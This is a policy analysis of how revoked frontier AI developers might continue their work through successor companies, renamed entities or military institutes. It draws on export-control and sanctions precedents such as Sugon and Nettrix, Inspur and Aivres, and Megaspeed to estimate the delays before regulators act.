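# Successor entities and renaming as ways around the revocation of an AI developer's license

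## What revoking an AI developer's license removes and what it leaves

A frontier AI license would permit its holder to train or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models under common rules. The organizations that train such models are called frontier AI developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Revocation means the licensing authority withdraws the license because its holder broke the rules. No international body issues such licenses today, though researchers and legislators have proposed versions of the idea since 2023.

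Revocation applies to an organization, but its people, machines and files remain. If the developer is state-backed, meaning that a government owns, funds, directs or protects it, that government can continue the work by founding a new company, using a subsidiary or handing the project to a military institute. A legally separate body that continues a revoked developer's work is a successor entity. Some successors would be open about their origins, and others would be front companies, which hide that they act for a restricted party.

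No one has ever revoked an international AI license, so the evidence on how this would go comes from export controls, sanctions, arms control and domestic licensing, which are imperfect comparisons. Sanctions lists restrict only the parties they name, so a company with a new name starts out unrestricted. Under a license requirement, a new company may not start work until the authority approves it. A renamed developer would therefore need either its own license or a government willing to let it work without one. This is formally harder than evading sanctions, but it may be easier in practice, because the officials responsible for stopping the unlicensed work could answer to the same government that wants it done.

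### What the license would permit, and to whom

Later work builds on the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments needed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. They thought licensing, the strictest enforcement option they discussed, was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

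The proposed license would cover wide deployment of a model and possibly its development. A deployment license resembles drug approval, in which a company may make a product but may not sell it until it has shown that the product meets the standards. The argument for a second license, covering development, is that a model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, insiders can leak it, and the developer may use it in-house for months or never intend to release it. The last possibility matters most for a state-backed developer. If the license covers only deployment to the public, revoking it has little effect on a developer whose main client is a defense ministry.

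Anderljung and colleagues add in a footnote that a regulator could license either the activity or the entity. A license for an activity might cover a single training run or a single model, and a developer that loses it could apply again for the next one. A license for an entity lets a particular company do frontier work in general. Withdrawing it stops all of that company's frontier work but does not by itself apply to a different company with the same people. The bound party is whoever the license's duties and revocation apply to, which could be a state, a firm, a facility or a person.

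Later proposals added detail to the scheme. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggested that each of three stages of frontier work (assembling the hardware, training and deployment) could have its own license. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, while OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, drew on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's authorization before any training run above a set amount of computation, and a second approval, based on agreed experiments, before deployment.

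Splitting the licenses gives a regulator more places to intervene, but revoking a license at one stage leaves the others in force. If OpenAI lost its training license in Smith's example, Microsoft would still hold a valid license for the building and the chips, and could take in another tenant.

### What changes legally on the day

Revoking a license only makes it unlawful for the holder to train or deploy frontier models. The company still exists, owns its property, employs its staff, owes its debts and can sign contracts. Taking any of that away requires a further legal act, such as an asset freeze, an order to delete the model or a ban on particular managers. Anderljung and colleagues use finance as their precedent. In the European Union, financial supervisors can withdraw the authorization that a bank needs to operate, but detailed laws govern what happens to the bank afterwards. The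 AI proposals contain little about what happens to a developer after revocation.

A developer may also have warning before its license is revoked. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses a US Supreme Court case in which Georgia had to give a motorist a hearing before taking away his driver's license, and argues that a court may require the same for an AI developer, with a likely exception for urgent danger. Hearings are fairer to the developer, but they also give it time to move staff and copy files. An authority can reduce this problem by issuing short-term licenses and declining to renew them, an approach that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would build into the chips.

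### Where licensing stands in late 2026

Internationally, there are only proposals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed existing treaties to work out what a hypothetical agreement on AI might contain and when its parties should be able to leave it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries adopt their own pre-approval rules for training runs, with an international agency to monitor them. In some versions, this would mean certifying states as well as firms.

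Three American states have laws on frontier developers, and none requires a license to develop. The Paypers, a trade publication, summarized the laws in November 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register through a state portal by 1 January 2027 and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits.

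Registration in New York identifies developers to the state but doesn't grant them a permission that the state could withdraw, so a developer that breaks the rules faces a fine but can keep training models. The revenue threshold also creates a successor problem, because a new company would start far below $500 million unless the law counted the revenue of its affiliates (companies that own it, belong to it, or share an owner or controller with it).

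Congress has passed none of the several bills and outlines before it. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closest to allowing revocation. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk." *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that as of 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Anthropic has circulated a much narrower draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act under it, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a near-term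 risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

US Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would license the company itself. Every AI company would need a federal charter, like those of national banks, and would have to renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need the approval of Congress. Jayapal released an outline of the act in October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline doesn't define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. A successor entity would use these two gaps to get around the loss of a charter.

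### The Fable 5 directive

The closest event to a revocation so far happened without any licensing law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that both models would be switched off for all users. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department had given it 90 minutes to comply.

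The controls were prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered, and its own tests indicated that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still spent the next two weeks on a fix. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organizations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

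The directive was legally an export control. Under the letter that ended it, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models," as it had for 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. HSF Kramer sees it as part of a wider shift toward "is informed" letters, which the Commerce Department uses to impose license requirements on one named exporter for particular products.

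Commentators quickly described the result as licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model, and that the rule had been introduced arbitrarily, without a testing process or agreed threshold. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) added that OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request and released it broadly only after officials agreed. It also noted that the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models without publishing it. However, the president's executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

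The label seems fair for releases, but it does not fit development, because nobody in the United States needs permission to train a model. During the 18 days, Anthropic lost only the use of two products. It kept its weights, staff and computing power, continued selling its other models, and trained an improved filter for Fable 5.

The episode is a limited guide to evasion because Anthropic wanted its models back on the market, had strong reasons to cooperate, and was dealing with its own government. It does show how fast an order can take effect against a developer that obeys. The order named one company and two models, and a letter that specific would not obviously cover a retrained model that another company offered under another name, although the department could presumably send that company a letter too.

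### What a developer consists of

Revocation affects the parts of a developer very differently. Nobody has timed the transfer of a whole frontier developer to another body, so the speeds below are estimates, accurate to an order of magnitude at best. They assume that both the developer and its government want the transfer.

| Part | What revocation does to it by itself | How fast it could pass to another body |
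|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Leaves them where they are, though the holder may no longer deploy the model | Minutes to hours for a copy |
| Code, data and training records | Nothing | Hours to days for a copy |
| Staff | Nothing; their employer may no longer give them frontier work | Days to weeks, through new contracts |
| Chips and data centers | Leaves them idle, or free for another user | Days to weeks for a change of tenant; months if the hardware has to move |
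| Money | Stops income from the model; leaves existing funds alone | Days |
| Customers | Ends their lawful access at once | Weeks to months, through new contracts |
| Legal personality | Removes one permission; the company survives | Cannot pass, but founding a new company takes days to weeks |

The model weights are the easiest asset to move and probably the most valuable. Salvador points out that they amount to a single computer file, and that having the file is equivalent to having trained the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and Anderljung and colleagues record that users had posted them on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms. A developer passing on its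 own weights would face no such restriction.

A developer's surrender of its model weights is hard to trust because it could have copied them first, and nothing in the surrendered file would reveal that. Destroying every copy would hurt the developer more, but a team that still had its code and chips could train the model again. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model takes several months, so the developer would lose perhaps that much time, plus the cost of the computing.

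Staff and chips are different, because an engineer or a data center cannot work in two places at once. Moving them leaves a gap that outsiders might notice. A successor also cannot quickly replace them, although it may not need to buy any hardware. Many developers rent their computing power, as Smith notes, and in that case a successor needs only a new rental contract.

The middle column shows that revocation takes away income and customers. That could put a purely commercial developer out of business within months. A state-backed developer is much less exposed, because a government can replace the lost revenue from its budget and become the main customer. Revocation alone therefore does the most harm to the developers that depend most on the market, and these are not the ones most likely to return under another name.

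### Ordinary reorganizations

AI developers often change their legal structure for reasons unrelated to regulators. In 2023 Alphabet merged Google Brain, a research group inside Google, with DeepMind, a London company it already owned, to form Google DeepMind. In early 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. In each case, researchers, models and computing power came under an organization with a different name or owner. An inspector who looked only at those facts could not tell a merger from an escape from revocation.

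The mergers involving Google Brain and xAI differ in two ways from a change made to escape a revocation. First, neither Google Brain nor xAI had lost a license, because there were no such licenses. Second, the old obligations are treated differently. In an ordinary merger, the new body names its predecessor and generally takes over its contracts and debts. A licensing regime could also make it take over the predecessor's safety duties and record of violations. A change made to escape a revocation is meant to move the assets to a new company while the revocation applies only to the old, empty one.

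Cases with mixed motives will be common. A developer under investigation might agree to a merger that makes commercial sense and closes a week after its license is revoked. Its managers could truthfully say they had planned it for a year. A regulator that had to prove they intended to evade the revocation would often lose, which is a reason to look at what the merger transferred and whether the developer's duties were transferred too.

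### An example: Developer A

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. Developer A has 1,500 staff, two data centers and one leading model, and a state fund owns 40 percent of it. When it loses its license on 1 January, it still has its staff, data centers and model at the end of that day.

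## How sanctioned firms have continued under new names and companies

If Developer A's staff and machines moved to a new company on 2 January, the harm would depend on how long that company could work before anyone stopped it. Sanctions and export controls give a rough idea of how long that might be. Many firms have carried on through other companies after governments restricted them, and some of those firms sell the hardware used to train AI models.

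The hardware cases involve the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled American goods. The department usually refuses the license. Each entry gives a party's name, known aliases and addresses, and suppliers check their customers against these. Until September 2025, an unlisted company could generally buy these goods without such a license, even if a listed company owned all of it.

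Sometimes a sanctioned organization could keep buying by using a different name. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology to its Entity List for using American processors in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The university went on buying as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that weren't on the list, according to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office. The new name barely hid the university's identity, since *guofang keji* is Chinese for "defense science and technology" and Hunan is the university's home province. The bureau added the name to the university's entry in June 2019, 52 months after the original listing. The purchases under that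 name may have lasted less than 52 months, because the notice doesn't say when the university began using it.

### Sugon and Nettrix

The same notice listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers that had publicly acknowledged having military customers. The bureau also listed Higon, a chip company majority-owned by Sugon, and two chip businesses in which Higon held stakes. It did not list Suma, a server manufacturer in which Sugon held 30 percent. A month later, Sugon sold its entire stake in Suma to a firm whose legal representative, Nie Hua, had been a senior vice president at Sugon, Asia Times found from public records.

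In December 2019, Qin Xiaoning, until then a Sugon vice president and head of its systems products division, formed Nettrix, another server maker, with about 200 former Sugon employees. Nettrix's vice president and chief technology officer had each spent more than a decade at Sugon. No restriction applied to Nettrix, and by December 2022 it had more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel, Nvidia and Broadcom. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers built around graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train AI models.

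More than the staff carried over from Sugon to Nettrix. A New York Times investigation in August 2024 reported that the executives still shared a complex in the city of Kunshan with Sugon, and that Nettrix had sold servers to several of Sugon's customers. The Entity List also suggests shared premises, since Sugon's 2019 entry and Nettrix's later one both include 15 Haitai Huake Street in Tianjin. Both entries also include addresses in the same Beijing software park, but that alone would mean little because such parks have many tenants.

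Nettrix's ownership is less clear. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it held no shares in Nettrix and only did business with it, and Nettrix has never published a list of its shareholders. Asia Times found a financial connection in the 2022 share prospectus of Hygon, a chip designer whose largest shareholder is Sugon. Qin, Nie and Sugon's president, Li Jun, were partners in an investment vehicle that owned 12.86 percent of Hygon. Qin's share was worth about $36 million in 2024, which gave the head of Nettrix a personal financial interest in Sugon's group.

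Nettrix denied helping Sugon get around the restrictions and said its sales broke no rules. Sugon pointed out that it had laid off hundreds of people after the 2019 listing. The layoffs plausibly explain some of the departures, because a firm that loses its suppliers does shed staff, and some of them will start companies. But when a division head leaves with some 200 colleagues, enters the same business and serves some of the same customers, it looks more like a planned move. Either way, Nettrix kept its right to buy chips, because hiring from a listed company did not put a new company on the list.

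In 2021, a public marketing brochure for one of Sugon's Intel-based servers mentioned both Suma and Nettrix, but the bureau took no action. Three years later, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, part of the New York Times investigation, Swanson and Fu described executives who had bypassed the restrictions by creating a new company. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called the bureau's job "enormously difficult" and blamed limited resources. The bureau's annual budget was $191 million.

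The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Nettrix on 25 March 2025, more than five years after the company opened and almost eight months after the newspaper's report. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) listed Nettrix, Suma and two related manufacturers for helping to develop China's largest supercomputers and for providing manufacturing capacity to Sugon. It does not claim that Nettrix was Sugon under another name. Officials therefore did not have to prove a succession, but they needed new evidence about the new company's conduct, even though its founders' previous employer had already been restricted.

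Asia Times reports that Sugon used the years of delay to move gradually to processors from Hygon and Loongson, another Chinese chip designer. By 2025 the group needed American processors less than it had in 2019, and the later listing could not undo that.

A third company, Changkuai, may also be a successor. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that Changkuai's ten recent patent applications all name the same three inventors, who also appear on patents from Sugon and Nettrix. Changkuai also markets its servers in almost the same words as Nettrix. Neither fact proves that Changkuai is a successor, but three shared inventors are less likely to be a coincidence than a shared software park.

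### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur Group, which makes servers and provides cloud computing, already had affiliates that could keep buying from American suppliers, so it did not need to found new companies. When the bureau listed Inspur on 2 March 2023, the entry covered the parent company but not its affiliates, and suppliers did not need permission to sell to them. Inspur directly held shares in about 30 firms, some of which had dozens of units of their own. The Taipei Times reported that White House and Commerce Department officials knew about the gap that month, and that people familiar with the matter said a fix might take several weeks.

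The bureau took two years to extend its listing of Inspur to the company's subsidiaries. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* recounts that chip companies spent part of that time trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries. On 25 March 2025, the day it listed Nettrix, the bureau added six of them, five in China and one in Taiwan, and accused them of acquiring American goods for military supercomputers. Most of the six had "Inspur" in their names, so the bureau cannot have spent the two years identifying them.

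Before the parent group's 2023 listing, Inspur's American business was called Inspur Systems and distributed the group's products from California. Asia Times traced the business through the filings of its owner, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, one of the six subsidiaries that the bureau later listed. In August 2023, five months after the parent group's listing, the owner's interim report called the wholly owned unit Aivres Systems. The owner's April 2024 annual report no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations. By November 2025, Inspur's stake in Aivres was 33 percent, according to the Wall Street Journal.

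The March 2025 notice that listed the six subsidiaries does not name Aivres, even as an alias, although some press accounts have included it among the companies listed. Asia Times reported in September 2026 that Aivres was still absent from the list, and the bureau's next additions, in November 2026, did not include it. Aivres has therefore stayed off the list for at least 44 months since its parent was listed.

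Two features of Aivres put it outside the usual restrictions. First, it is an American company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* explains that the restrictions on its Chinese part-owner do not bind it, provided it follows the export rules that apply to any American seller. Second, Inspur's 33 percent stake is below the threshold in the ownership test for foreign companies, which covers those that listed parties own by half or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which introduced the test in September 2025, suspended it for a year that November. The public record doesn't show whether Inspur cut its stake to get below 50 percent. It gives the stake at two dates more than two years apart, and the reduction may have come before anyone had drafted the test.

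The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the most advanced that Nvidia sold. These computers ultimately served customers including the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba. In one deal, an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks holding 2,304 Blackwell chips for about $100 million, after Aivres reportedly found it a tenant, the Chinese AI startup INF Tech. In response to the newspaper's findings, an Nvidia spokesman said the company sells only to well-known partners and works with them to comply with the export rules.

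None of this was necessarily illegal, which makes Aivres a worse precedent for a licensing regime than an outright smuggler would be. Investigators can prosecute a smuggler under existing law, but a lawful affiliate can keep trading until someone changes the rule or adds its name to the blacklist. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which relays the New York Times report, but the state of the inquiry is unclear.

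### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles a front company more than a successor, since no one has shown that it continued the business of a listed firm. The United States has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole since October 2022, so any Chinese developer, listed or not, would benefit from a foreign company that could buy them. American investigators suspected Megaspeed of being such a company, which it denies.

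Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that company filings date Megaspeed to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, and that it became Megaspeed in March 2023. Press accounts date it to 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, which has state investors, spun off its Singapore operation. Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, formed in October 2023, now owns Megaspeed, and the two companies have the same two officers. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. The research group C4ADS (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. Even after two years of official investigation, C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's web of ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

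The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That September its officials visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, according to *黃仁勳旁謎樣女人 竟是晶片偷渡要角？*, the Taiwanese business site 自由財經's account of another New York Times investigation. The officials suspected that some of the chips were on their way to China but had no firm proof. Most of Megaspeed's chips had come through the American arm of a Chinese firm under sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. The account names neither the firm nor its American arm, but the description fits Inspur and Aivres. If so, one company not on the Entity List was selling to another, and neither sale needed to involve a listed party.

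According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which MeriTalk summarized, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and did a check with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the same month. Later that year, Nvidia still said that it had no evidence of smuggling and that Megaspeed's owner had no Chinese shareholders.

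The bureau added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Nvidia therefore did more to limit Megaspeed's purchases than the listing did. A licensing authority might get similar help from chipmakers and cloud companies, which can refuse a customer without a hearing or an interagency vote. The authority could not rely on that help, because a supplier gives up revenue each time it refuses.

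Politics accounts for part of the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the department had added no one to the list since October 2025. It had put off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, while the Trump administration tried to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Megaspeed's listing followed two weeks of publicity about an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. The treasury secretary had complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the list. No new finding about chips came out in those two weeks, so the scandal probably determined when the company was listed.

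Even then, people disagreed about what the listing did. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacked the usual footnote extending a restriction to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. The bureau's spokesman answered that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a license was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports the bureau's position, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, but says Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker chips and networking equipment. The listing does not affect chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry went further than Washington on this point, announcing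 that it would advise the country's data centers not to provide space or services to the seven companies.

An authority that listed every linked company on the first day would list more companies by mistake. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls its listing a mistake and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. The article also points out that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove that anyone committed a crime.

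### Two shipping lines and a crypto exchange

Older sanctions cases follow the same pattern with different assets. In September 2008 the US Treasury sanctioned the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines for carrying cargo for Iran's military programs. Over the next two years the line renamed many of its ships, often dropping the word "Iran", registered them under other flags and transferred them on paper to shell companies in Europe and Asia. In October 2010 the Treasury extended the sanctions to 37 front companies in Germany, Malta and Cyprus. It could match the ships' old and new names because every large merchant ship has an identification number that stays the same when its name, owner or flag changes.

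North Korea's Ocean Maritime Management operated the *Chong Chon Gang*, a freighter that Panama stopped in July 2013 with Cuban weapons hidden under sacks of sugar. A UN Security Council committee sanctioned the company a year later. The council's panel of experts on North Korea then reported that most of the company's ships had new names and that other companies had replaced it in shipping records. In March 2016, 19 months after the committee's decision, the Security Council listed 31 ships by their permanent identification numbers, so changing a ship's name or its owner on paper no longer helped it avoid the sanctions.

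Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. It needed a replacement only when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains in March 2025 and Tether, the issuer of a widely used digital dollar, froze some of its funds. Within weeks, its customers could recover their balances at Grinex, an exchange set up in Kyrgyzstan a few months earlier. Blockchain analysts, who trace payments through cryptocurrencies' public transaction records, connected the two exchanges almost immediately. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August.

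Grinex operated for five months before it was restricted, a much shorter time than any of the hardware companies. I think this was partly because its business was to give Garantex's customers their money back, and it had to make its connection to Garantex known to attract them. A successor to a state-backed AI developer would not need to publicize its connection, since its main customer would already know who it was.

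### How long the restrictions took

Each delay in the table runs from the original restriction, or from when the new company appeared if that was later. Megaspeed had no restricted predecessor, so its delay runs from when the American investigation began, some time between January and September 2024.

| Restricted party | New name or other company | When the restriction reached it | Delay in months |
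|---|---|---|---|
| Garantex | Grinex (active from March 2025) | August 2025 | 5 |
| Ocean Maritime Management (July 2014) | Renamed ships under other companies | March 2016 | 19 |
| Inspur (March 2023) | Six subsidiaries | March 2025 | 24 |
| IRISL (September 2008) | Front companies in Europe | October 2010 | Up to 25 |
| Chinese chip buyers (October 2022) | Megaspeed (under investigation from 2024) | November 2026 | 26 to 34 |
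| Inspur (March 2023) | Aivres | Still unlisted in November 2026 | At least 44 |
| National University of Defense Technology (February 2015) | An alias | June 2019 | Up to 52 |
| Sugon (June 2019) | Nettrix (founded December 2019) | March 2025 | 63 |
| Sugon (June 2019) | Suma | March 2025 | 69 |

Where the record allows a judgment, finding the company took up little of this time. Officials knew about Inspur's affiliates in the first month and were inside Megaspeed's data center 26 months before they listed it. Nettrix and Suma appeared in a Sugon brochure four years before their listing. Better detection would have shortened these delays only a little, because most of the time was spent gathering evidence to support a listing, waiting for staff, and deciding whether to antagonize the Chinese government.

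The delays come only from detected cases, mostly ones that journalists or UN experts found worth describing. Companies that remain hidden would add longer delays to the table. C4ADS warns that its count of diverted chips almost certainly understates the volume, since it includes only chips mentioned in public documents. There is also some bias in the other direction, because front companies rarely make the news if a supplier rejects their first order. I think the companies that stay hidden bias the table more, but no one has the data to show it.

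A listed firm also differs from a developer that has lost its license. Nettrix needed no approval to open, but an unlicensed successor would break the rules as soon as it began frontier work. Officials would not have to spend years gathering other evidence against it.

That saves time only where the local government enforces the rule. Swanson and Fu note that China does not consider the chip sales illegal. Singapore has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes fraud under its own laws. A treaty might oblige both governments to act, but it would give them little reason to do so if they were backing the successor.

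Running a laboratory is also harder than buying chips. A trading company needs a bank account, a supplier and a few officers. Megaspeed's filings list only two officers, while Nettrix needed about 200 people. Developer A has 1,500, and its successor would have to bring over enough of them to train a frontier model and then keep a large data center running for months, which would give outsiders more to notice. But a successor that inherited Developer A's data centers would not have to make purchases like those that exposed Aivres and Megaspeed. It could also rent computing power abroad, although an American rule of November 2026 requires licenses for some of the chips that foreign data centers would use to serve Chinese companies.

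### What AI developers could do in the meantime

A delay of 24 months was bad enough for controls on servers. It could matter much more in AI, where the product changes quickly. One common measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Suppose this length doubles about every four months, in line with some recent estimates. In 24 months, the time that the bureau took to list Inspur's subsidiaries, it would double six times:

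24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, and 2⁶ = 64.

If Developer A's model could complete one-hour tasks when the authority revoked its license, a successor that kept up with the field would have a model capable of 64-hour tasks, or eight full working days, by the time the restriction applied to it. If the delay were five months, as it was for Grinex, the successor's model could complete tasks of about 2.4 hours.

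A successor might well fall behind, because it would have lost some staff and perhaps its access to new chips. If it progressed half as fast, with task length doubling every eight months, it would reach eight-hour tasks after two years. Nettrix's delay of 63 months would span almost 16 doublings at the faster rate of one every four months, but a trend extended that far is weak evidence.

The calculation does not measure how dangerous a model would be at any of these task lengths, and a successor may have stopped training and be running only the old model. But it suggests that an authority cannot treat a late restriction as equivalent to a prompt one. Suppose Developer A lost its license because its safeguards were too weak for a model that could do an hour's work unaided. Two years later, the authority would be trying to stop a company whose model could work unaided for more than a week,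 and whose safeguards no inspector had examined since the revocation.

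## Moving a revoked program into a military or state institute

Reporters used a share prospectus, interim reports and an old marketing brochure to connect the companies Nettrix and Aivres to their predecessors. A government that moves a revoked developer into a military institute produces far fewer such documents, because it can transfer the staff, buildings and machines by decree, without a sale. The institute has no shareholders, so an ownership test can't be applied to it. Secrecy law keeps any remaining records closed, and an employee who described the move to a reporter could go to prison.

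The legal difference matters more. A successor company that trains a frontier model without a license breaks the rules, even if nobody notices for years, but a military institute that trains the same model may not, because much of the existing law and at least one detailed proposal for an international regime exclude military AI. The licensing authority could then know where Developer A's people had gone and still have no violation to act on.

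A civilian state institute, such as a national research laboratory, also has no shares to trace, but it usually publishes some of its work and would normally stay inside the regime. The state gains most by moving the program into a military body.

### How AI rules leave out military work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. The plan covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes" such as military or intelligence work.

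They had three reasons for the limit. Private firms were doing most of the frontier work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Civilian regulation also looked feasible, because governments were already discussing it and aviation and shipping offered working models. Finally, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want to delay civilian rules until it succeeded. They still called military AI an urgent problem, and they expected civilian standards to influence military systems eventually, since armed forces rely on civilian technology.

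These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but they are weaker once a developer has a motive to change category. A government can satisfy both parts of the definition in a day. A state fund's 40 percent stake in Developer A would probably not amount to direct state authority, but a decree placing its staff under the defense ministry would. The government also decides what the work is for, and outsiders can't check the stated purpose if the work is secret. After the change, the same team could keep training the same general-purpose model on the same chips.

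The penalties might not apply to the move either. A state would lose its certification for failing to meet the standards for civilian AI, and closing the worst offender might make its civilian sector look more compliant. The state would then keep its access to imported chips, some of which could go to the military. Trager and colleagues also suggest exploring a registry of AI hardware with a unique identifier for each item. The registry would record the transfer of Developer A's chips to the defense ministry only if the ministry had to report them.

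Current law has similar exclusions. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization uses them. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defense. The word "exclusively" narrows the European exemption, because a military institute that also sold its model to civilian customers would lose the exemption for those sales.

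### Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement

Nuclear inspection has a better-designed exemption. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out its standard agreement with them. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty doesn't ban, such as fueling a submarine's reactor.

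The state must first inform the IAEA and make clear that the use does not conflict with any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will make the material into a nuclear explosive while inspections are suspended. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances of the exemption. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity."

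The exemption exists because the treaty prohibits nuclear explosives but no other military use, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023). For the same reason, the note the drafting committee worked from already included language on material in non-peaceful activities. No state had used the exemption by 2023, although Brazil and Australia had begun talks with the agency about nuclear-powered submarines.

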